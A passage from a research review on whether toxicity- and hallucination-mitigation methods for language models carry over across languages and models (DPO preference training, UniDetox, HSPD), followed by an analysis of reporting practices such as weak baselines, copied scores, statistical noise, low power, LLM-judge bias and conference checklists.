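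The human raters read only answers from Qwen2, the model with the least repetition, so their agreement with the classifier is weak evidence of how well it handles damaged text from the other five models.

### English training and 17 languages

Preference training has a much better record. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) used DPO to train models on 24,576 pairs of English continuations, one toxic and one not. They tested the models on RTP-LX, a set of about 1,000 prompts that includes professional translations from RealToxicityPrompts and prompts written for particular cultures. For each prompt, they generated 25 continuations in each of 17 languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian, Korean and Russian, and scored them for toxicity with Perspective.

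The table gives toxicity probability and average toxicity (the mean score of all the continuations), both averaged over the 17 languages, along with perplexity, where lower usually means more fluent text:

| | Toxicity probability | Average toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% → 3.9% | 0.121 → 0.028 | 18.7 → 23.7 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% → 6.3% | 0.122 → 0.033 | 18.6 → 25.4 |
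| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% → 14.5% | 0.139 → 0.054 | 19.1 → 21.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% → 21.4% | 0.142 → 0.061 | 14.3 → 17.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% → 20.1% | 0.184 → 0.063 | 16.3 → 19.9 |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8% → 23.2% | 0.150 → 0.062 | 15.8 → 18.3 |

These are large reductions on models from several developers. The models also became somewhat less fluent, as perplexity rose on every one. Repetition is unlikely to explain the reductions, because the variety of two-word phrases hardly changed on mGPT and BLOOM and fell by 6% to 15% on the other three.

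The smaller models improved most, but size may not be the reason. Li and colleagues trained all the weights of the two smallest models. For the others, they trained only a small add-on with less than 2% as many weights as the model itself, and they think this limited the improvement.

To find out why English training works in other languages, the researchers searched mGPT for neurons that promote toxic words. They found 36, out of 196,608, that were active during toxic continuations. Some promoted words for the same idea in several languages, such as "sex" in English, Spanish and Russian. Manually reducing the activity of these 36 neurons lowered average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. DPO had also made them less active in every language.

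The effect was weakest in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the four languages with the least text in mGPT's training data. Li and colleagues also measured how well the model's activations matched a sentence in each language to its English translation. Toxicity fell more in languages with better matches (correlation 0.73). English training would probably help less in languages with even less training text, but the researchers couldn't test this because Perspective doesn't cover those languages.

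### Detoxifying text from another model

UniDetox carries detoxification from one model to another by means of text. Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025), in *UNIDETOX*, first trained a copy of GPT-2 XL on 25,150 examples of hate speech. They then generated new text by contrastive decoding, favouring words that the original GPT-2 found more probable than the hateful copy did:

score = log P_original(text) − log P_hateful(text)

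Finally, they trained other models on this text. There is a mathematical reason to expect the text to work on GPT-2. To a first approximation, high-scoring text pushes the model's weights in the opposite direction from the hate-speech training. This argument doesn't cover models with different weights, so only an experiment could show whether the text would work on them.

The test used prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups, and Detoxify scored 25 continuations of each prompt. The hate speech had been about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, so prompts about disabled people tested whether the effect extended to a new subject.

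A second group has since repeated the experiment. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, trained the same four models on the text that Lu and colleagues had released, mostly with the same settings. This is the toxicity probability for prompts about disabled people:

| | Lu and colleagues | Shao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 41% → 25% | 40% → 25% |
| OPT 6.7B | 82% → 17% | 84% → 18% |
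| Falcon 7B | 53% → 27% | 56% → 28% |
| Llama 2 7B | 49% → 26% | 55% → 25% |

The agreement is very close, and Shao and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had no incentive to make UniDetox look good. They also reran DExperts. It halved Falcon's toxicity probability on the groups covered by the hate speech, from 59% to 29%, but lowered GPT-2's only from 54% to 48%. The GPT-2 result needs checking because its perplexity, diversity and exam accuracy match Lu and colleagues' to the last digit, so part of the row may have been copied. The UniDetox results differ slightly from the originals in most columns, as expected from new runs.

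UniDetox also reduced toxicity more than a short safety instruction did. On the groups covered by the hate speech, the instruction lowered OPT's toxicity probability from 78% to 67% and barely changed Falcon's or Llama 2's, while UniDetox lowered all three to between 28% and 33%. But none of these models was trained as a chatbot, and a chat model would probably follow the instruction better.

The gains depended on a fairly high learning rate. At a fifth of that rate, UniDetox lowered Llama 2's toxicity probability only from 58% to 55%. At the higher rate, Llama 2's accuracy on the MMLU exam fell from 41.7% to 36.3%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost about a third of its margin over chance. Shao and colleagues found a smaller loss on Llama 2 but similar ones on OPT and Falcon.

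The treated models' continuations also became more alike. For Llama 2, the variety of two-word phrases fell by more than 40% in both studies. Less variety can by itself lower toxicity probability, the chance that at least one of a prompt's continuations is toxic. If each of 25 independent continuations has a 5% chance of being toxic, there is a 72% chance that at least one will be. If all 25 are identical, that chance is only 5%, even though average toxicity is the same. Li and colleagues' results avoid this problem because average toxicity fell too. The UniDetox comparisons use only measures that depend on the worst continuation, so some of the gain could come from less varied text.

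Shao and colleagues' own method, HSPD, has a language model rewrite hateful texts politely and then trains other models on the rewrites. It reduced toxicity probability further, to between 13% and 18% on the covered groups. But Llama 2's perplexity rose from 7.5 to 18.4, and phrase variety fell by about half.

### Why some reductions carried over

The successful methods trained models on many texts, while DINM changed part of one layer to block one attack. That difference is a plausible reason for their better results, but the tests differed too:

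| | Training material | Task in the test | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINM | One attack per edit | Refusing harmful requests | An independent group |
| English preference training | 24,576 pairs of continuations | Continuing toxic prompts | The team that claimed the transfer |
| UniDetox | A set of generated texts | Continuing statements about minority groups | Its developers, then a rival group |

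How well training carries over to other languages may depend as much on the task as on the method. Li and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which training models in English to refuse harmful requests carried over poorly, even to Chinese. Refusing requires a model to recognise a harmful request however someone phrases it, while continuing a text politely mainly requires it to avoid certain words and ideas. The 36 neurons in mGPT suggest that models share some of these words and ideas across languages.

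The evidence for preference training is also a little more independent than it appears from the table. Li and colleagues took their training pairs and most of their set-up from Andrew Lee and colleagues, who had studied detoxification in English. They were therefore testing another group's method on new models, though the finding about languages is their own. To separate the effect of the method from that of the task, researchers could apply DINM and preference training to the same models, test both on the same translated attacks, and count repeated words as failures.

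## Which reporting practices make progress look larger than it is?

Judging by the re-tests described so far, weak baselines exaggerate progress the most. Copied scores are also common in neighbouring fields and probably in this one, as are tests too small to distinguish a gain from chance.

None of the main audits covers hallucination or toxicity papers specifically. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) reviews 769 machine translation papers. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) covers language-understanding benchmarks, translation and human ratings of text.

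Two studies of checklists come closer because they cover general NLP conferences, which presumably include some work on hallucination and toxicity, though neither study reports that work separately. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 submissions from 2020 and 2021. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analysed 3,214 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a leading conference.

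### Weak baselines and uneven tuning

A new method looks better when the baselines it is compared with run under worse conditions. The clearest case in hallucination research is contrastive decoding, which lost most of its gain when the baseline was greedy decoding instead of random sampling.

Uneven tuning has the same effect but is harder to spot. Suppose two methods each score 70% with their default settings and 74% with their best ones. A team that tunes only its own method will report a four-point lead. Fazli and colleagues' comparison of captioning methods had this weakness.

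Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a similar case from another part of machine learning. A paper reported that its new optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training, beat a widely used one. Another researcher found that the older optimizer had been badly tuned, but posted this only on Twitter, saying that the research community would not value a paper about it.

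None of these audits measured how often baselines get less tuning than the new method. The checklist that Magnusson and colleagues studied has items for the range of settings tried and the number of trials, but none for whether the baselines got as many trials as the new method. More encouragingly, Marie and colleagues noticed that baselines in translation research had become stronger over the decade.

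The remedy is to give every method the same number of trials and to include the simple alternatives in the comparison. For hallucination, those are greedy decoding, beam search and a one-line instruction. For toxicity, they include a word filter and an output filter.

### Copied scores

Comparing a method with a score copied from another paper is fair only if both papers used the same test data, prompt, decoding settings and scorer. Outdated Perspective scores made such comparisons misleading for toxicity, and copying CHAIR scores is just as risky because they depend so much on the prompt.

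Translation researchers rarely copied scores from earlier papers before 2015, but nearly 40% of the 2019 and 2020 papers that Marie and colleagues read did so. Most of the scores were for BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference. To show that copied scores may not be comparable, Marie and colleagues took one system's Chinese-to-English translations and changed only how a program split the text into words and standardised its punctuation before scoring. BLEU rose from 36.6 to 39.5, a larger gain than many translation papers report.

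The systems being compared can also differ in their training data. Researchers often drop very long sentences before training and rarely mention it. When Marie and colleagues lowered the maximum sentence length from 120 to 60 tokens, an English-to-German system's score fell from 30.9 to 26.6. They found that 38.5% of papers from 2019 and 2020 claimed a method was superior after comparing systems that used different data.

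These problems often occur together. In 38 of the papers from those two years (17.4%), the authors relied on BLEU alone, copied at least some of the scores, did not use a standard scoring tool, ran no significance test, and compared systems with different data. Their conclusions could still be right, but the experiments don't support them. The audit stops in 2020, so practice may have changed since.

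SacreBLEU, a tool released in 2018, partly solves the problem by standardising the calculation and printing a line that records the settings. Two scores with the same line are comparable. But some researchers left the line out, and others compared SacreBLEU scores with scores from different tools. CHAIR and RealToxicityPrompts would benefit from a similar line listing the prompt, token limit, decoding settings, number of samples, and the scorer's version or date.

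Even a perfectly matched score comes without the outputs behind it, so nobody can check which individual answers changed. Knowing that would make the comparison much more precise.

### How large is the noise?

A benchmark score would change somewhat if researchers had picked different photographs or questions. The standard error measures how much. For a score that is a share of items, such as accuracy or CHAIR-S, it is:

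standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The standard error of a score is √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the score and n is the number of items. If half of 500 captions name an absent object, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 500), or 2.2 points. The difference between two independent scores that each have this standard error has a standard error √2 times as large, or 3.2 points. By the usual 95% standard, a difference has to be about twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

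Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, recommends comparing two systems item by item instead. A crowded photograph is hard to caption with or without a mitigation method, and this shared difficulty cancels out when both systems caption the same photographs. For results that are simply right or wrong, the standard error becomes:

paired standard error = √((share of items that changed − difference²) ÷ n)

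Suppose a method lowers CHAIR-S from 50% to 46% on 500 captions. If it fixed 50 captions and spoiled 30, the result changed for 16% of the captions. The paired standard error is √((0.16 − 0.04²) ÷ 500), or 1.8 points, so the four-point gain is unlikely to be chance. If the method fixed 100 captions and spoiled 80, the gain is still four points, but the standard error is 2.7 points and chance is a plausible explanation. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper reports only 50% and 46%.

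Most papers don't publish results for each item, but Wang found a useful shortcut. Across many benchmarks, the paired standard error of a difference was about the same as the ordinary standard error of one score. The table applies this to CHAIR and to the 9,000 POPE questions that Bendre and colleagues used:

| | CHAIR-S of 50%, 500 captions | POPE accuracy of 85.5%, 9,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
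| Standard error of one score | 2.2 points | 0.37 points |
| Standard error of a difference, independent scores | 3.2 points | 0.52 points |
| Difference needed, independent scores | 6.2 points | 1.0 point |
| Difference needed, paired, by Wang's shortcut | 4.4 points | 0.7 points |

In Bendre and colleagues' test, SID scored 0.4 points higher than greedy decoding on POPE, while VCD and ICD each scored 0.5 points lower. None of these differences is clear by this standard. The standard may be too strict here because it is based on pairs of different models, and one model's answers with and without a method should agree more often than two different models' answers do.

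However, the POPE figures are calculated as if all 9,000 questions were independent, when there are only 500 photographs with 18 questions each. If a model misreads a blurry photograph, it may get several of the questions about it wrong. The usual correction multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (m − 1) × r), where m is the number of questions per photograph and r is the correlation between their results. A correlation of just 0.1 raises the standard error from 0.37 to 0.61 points. Wang's analysis omits this correction.

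### Repeated runs

Some papers run a benchmark three or five times and report the spread of the scores. This captures what Wang calls prediction noise, which comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. It leaves out data noise, which comes from the choice of questions:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

With greedy decoding, five runs on the same photographs should give almost the same score, but a different set of 500 photographs could still change it by two points or more.

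Repeated runs also help because averaging several sampled answers to each question removes much of the prediction noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with accuracy near 50% would need to differ by 11 points for a researcher to tell them apart by treating their scores as independent. Pairing the scores by question lowers that to 8 points, and adding averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, mostly maths and programming, so the reductions could be different for captions or toxicity.

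Methods that involve training or set-up data have another source of random variation. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared two model compression methods that each use a small sample of text to choose their settings. Drawing a different sample from the same collection changed which method did better in five of eight comparisons. Preference training and DExperts also depend on random choices made during training, and a single training run can't show how much those choices affect the results.

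Singh's results also bear on claims that a method reduces hallucination with no loss of general ability. In 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, the share of items whose result changed was typically about five times the difference in accuracy. In 128 of the 145 comparisons where the two accuracies were identical, the models got different items right. Showing that two models are within two points of each other typically takes about 1,900 items if their results are compared item by item, and 7,700 if they aren't. Singh checked 16 published claims that compression did no harm, and in none of them was the largest acceptable difference set in advance.

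### Small tests exaggerate gains

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. Low power causes tests to miss real gains, and it also inflates the estimated size of the gains that do reach significance.

Card and colleagues use the example of two chatbots, where 65% of people prefer one of them. A test with 100 people has more than an 80% chance of detecting this preference, while a test with 25 people has about a 30% chance. With 25 people, the result is statistically significant only if at least 18 of them, or 72%, choose the better chatbot. Every significant result in its favor therefore overstates the true 65%, and readers will see only these inflated figures if nonsignificant results go unpublished.

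Card and colleagues collected claimed improvements on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, to see how common low statistical power is. Most of the papers reported no significance test, so the researchers estimated how often each pair of models would have agreed. Only 46% of the comparisons probably had enough power.

Of 117 comparisons based on human ratings in 41 EMNLP 2019 papers, 69% used 100 items or fewer, and three ratings per item was the most common number. Given how much raters usually vary, a test of that size could reliably detect only a difference of at least about a fifth of the scale, or 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. It could confirm a large fall in toxicity, but probably not a small advantage over a rival method.

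Significance tests have not become routine. Marie and colleagues report that the share of translation papers using them peaked at 65% in 2011 and fell sharply after 2016. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 papers introducing benchmarks reported any statistics.

A significance test can also mislead if the scores come from an LLM judge. The test assumes that the judge's errors are random, but a judge may consistently favour longer or more confident answers. If a method makes answers longer, its advantage with that judge will look more certain with every item added. Arawjo shows that this can produce false findings even when the judge agrees well with people, and recommends a correction that uses a small set of human labels. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

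corrected score = judge's average on all items + average of (human score − judge's score) on the labelled items

Suppose a judge rates 60% of a model's answers true before treatment and 70% after. If people check the answers and find that the first score was accurate but the second was eight points too high, the corrected gain is two points, not ten. Their labels also add noise, so a very small sample may leave the result uncertain.

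### Many chances to win

Researchers can also produce an apparent gain by trying many settings or measures and reporting the best. Suppose ten settings of a decoding method all have no effect, leaving the true CHAIR-S at 50%. If their scores vary independently with a standard error of 2.2 points, the lowest of the ten will average 46.6%. A paper that reports only that setting will, on average, show a false gain of 3.4 points. In practice the settings would be tested on the same photographs, so their scores would move together and the false gain would be smaller.

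Tuning on one set of items and testing on another prevents this. This is easy for CHAIR because MSCOCO contains far more than 500 photographs. TruthfulQA is small, but researchers can still split it, as Li and colleagues did for ITI. The checklist that Magnusson and colleagues studied has an item for reporting scores on the tuning data next to each test score, which helps readers notice a suspicious gap between the two. None of the audits counted how many papers tuned on their test data.

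Having a choice of measures creates the same problem. Researchers working with images can choose among three versions of POPE, scored by accuracy or F1, two CHAIR scores, and several other benchmarks. If a method has no effect and a team tries ten independent measures, there is a 22% chance that at least one will show a significant improvement. The chance is lower for related measures, because they tend to rise and fall together.

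By contrast, 82% of translation papers in 2019 and 2020 used only BLEU, without another metric or human ratings. This leaves researchers less room to pick a flattering measure, but it hides disagreement between measures. In a 2020 competition on translating Japanese into English, one system led another by 1.1 BLEU points, but human evaluators ranked the other system higher. That system also scored higher, by a tiny margin, on chrF, a metric that compares sequences of letters.

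Scoring choices that papers barely mention can affect results more than the metric they name. When Singh changed only the rule a program used to find the final answer in a model's maths solutions, measured accuracy on the same text rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. Researchers could prevent most of these false gains by choosing the main measure and its settings before the experiment, then reporting every measure they tried. Magesh and colleagues did something similar when they preregistered their questions for legal research tools.

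### Old models

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, examined how far published evaluations fall behind current models. They found 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming. For 12,668 of them, they could compare the tested model with the best one available at the time, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks.

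The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap was growing by about four points a year. But most papers don't state when the tests took place, so the audit had to estimate many dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the scale, the median gap was 3.52 points. Either the estimated dates exaggerate the gap, or researchers who report dates tend to use newer models.

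The audit doesn't cover mitigation papers, where testing an old model can have the opposite effect. It makes AI look less capable in a test of medical knowledge, but it can make a mitigation method look more useful. If a method removes a quarter of all errors, it lowers an error rate of 40% by ten points but an error rate of 8% by only two points. It may remove less than a quarter on the newer model, because the easiest errors may already be gone. LLaVA-1.5, from 2023, is still a standard model for testing mitigation methods for vision-language models, although Cui and colleagues found that a newer model with no mitigation beat most versions of LLaVA-1.5 that had it.

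Researchers have good reasons to keep using old models. Using them allows comparison with earlier methods, and steering and most decoding methods need access that companies rarely give to their best models. Adding one recent open model would usually be enough to show whether the gain is still relevant.

Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Among full papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% report whether reasoning was on or off. They propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI for reporting such details, and suggest that journals enforce it and funders make it a condition of grants. The checklist is too new for anyone to know whether it helps.

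### Missing negative results

If 40 teams each test a useless method, on average one of them will find a significant improvement by chance. Readers will be misled if that team publishes and the other 39 don't. Low statistical power makes this worse, because a measured improvement then has to be large to be significant.

Nobody can count unpublished papers directly, but if small studies get published only when they find large effects, published effects should shrink as studies get larger. Card and colleagues looked for this pattern in the human evaluations from EMNLP 2019 and found only a weak correlation between study size and effect size (−0.07), which could easily be chance. This result neither confirms nor rules out selective publication. The unpublished optimizer finding shows one way that negative results go missing.

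### Do checklists work?

Many conferences now require authors to fill in a checklist when they submit a paper. Magnusson and colleagues compared the answers with an earlier manual check of 50 papers from EMNLP 2018, which predated the checklist. Reporting had increased for eight of ten items, including summary statistics and the settings used.

That comparison favours the checklist because the later figures are self-reported. At NeurIPS 2019, a large machine learning conference, 38.8% of authors said they had supplied code, but reviewers confirmed it for only 27.7%. In Magnusson and colleagues' data, 45.9% of submissions were reported to link to code. If reviewers confirmed the same proportion of these reports, the figure would fall to about 33%. Reporting also barely changed across the four conferences Magnusson and colleagues studied, which suggests any improvement had levelled off.

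Most reviewers (77%) called the checklist somewhat or very useful. Papers with more "Yes" answers were more likely to be accepted, except those that answered "Yes" to everything, which did worse than the trend. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of those authors answered "Yes" without considering each item.

They recommended publishing the answers so that readers could hold authors to them, and EMNLP 2025 did. The results were mixed. Jinnath and Zhao found that authors answered "Yes" more often to questions about reproducibility than to those about ethics. But about 45% of the explanations for a "No" in the main part of the conference were blank or no longer than ten words. In 15.5% of the checklists there, authors contradicted themselves, for example by saying that they had used no datasets or other research materials and then that they had documented them. (The abstract gives 6%,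 which doesn't match the 281 cases among 1,809 papers.)

Word count is a crude measure, since a short explanation can be good. Jinnath and Zhao also had no earlier answers to compare with, so they can't tell whether publication made authors more careful. Their simplest suggestion is for the form to reject blank explanations and contradictory answers automatically.

A checklist is at best a record of what the researchers did. Researchers who compare a carefully tuned method with a weak baseline can still truthfully tick every box.

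### Credit for reruns and refutations

ReproNLP gives researchers a place to publish reruns of human evaluations, and some conferences now do the same for other work. ECIR, a conference on search technology, has a reproducibility track that doesn't require the rerun to succeed, and its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* excludes authors who rerun their own experiments. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge began in 2018 as a small community experiment and was due to become an official NeurIPS track this year, according to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*. These tracks should make it easier to publish a failed replication, but there is no evidence yet that they change how other researchers report their results.

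Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences to create a track for refutations and critiques. It would accept papers showing that a published result is wrong, and papers arguing that a reproducible result doesn't support the conclusion drawn from it. The critique of contrastive decoding would be the second kind, because the original gains over sampling were real. Reviewers would judge whether a critique was rigorous, important and constructive. The original authors could respond, and the conference would link the critique to the paper it criticises.

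Some researchers argue that large machine learning conferences have no good way to correct a paper after accepting it. Critics turn to blogs and social media, where no independent expert checks the criticism and many readers never see it. One critique published in Distill, a small online journal, received only 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised.

Schaeffer and colleagues discuss objections to the proposed track. One is that conferences already accept important critiques, including an award-winning paper that questioned years of reported progress in reinforcement learning. They reply that such papers have a harder time in review because reviewers are often indifferent to the criticized work, or sometimes connected to it. Another objection is that the track would attract petty or hostile papers, which they hope strict review would prevent.

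Critiques can also be wrong. In one case, researchers reported that a defence against manipulated images did not work, then found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. Giving the original authors a chance to respond would help, but a mistaken refutation that a conference had approved could still do a lot of damage.

The evidence for the proposal is mostly anecdotal, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. The proposal would probably also help users of some methods more than others. Reviewers would favour critiques of influential papers, so a re-test of VCD or DoLa would have a good chance of acceptance. A failed replication of one of the hundreds of lesser-known methods might still be publishable only in a reproducibility track.
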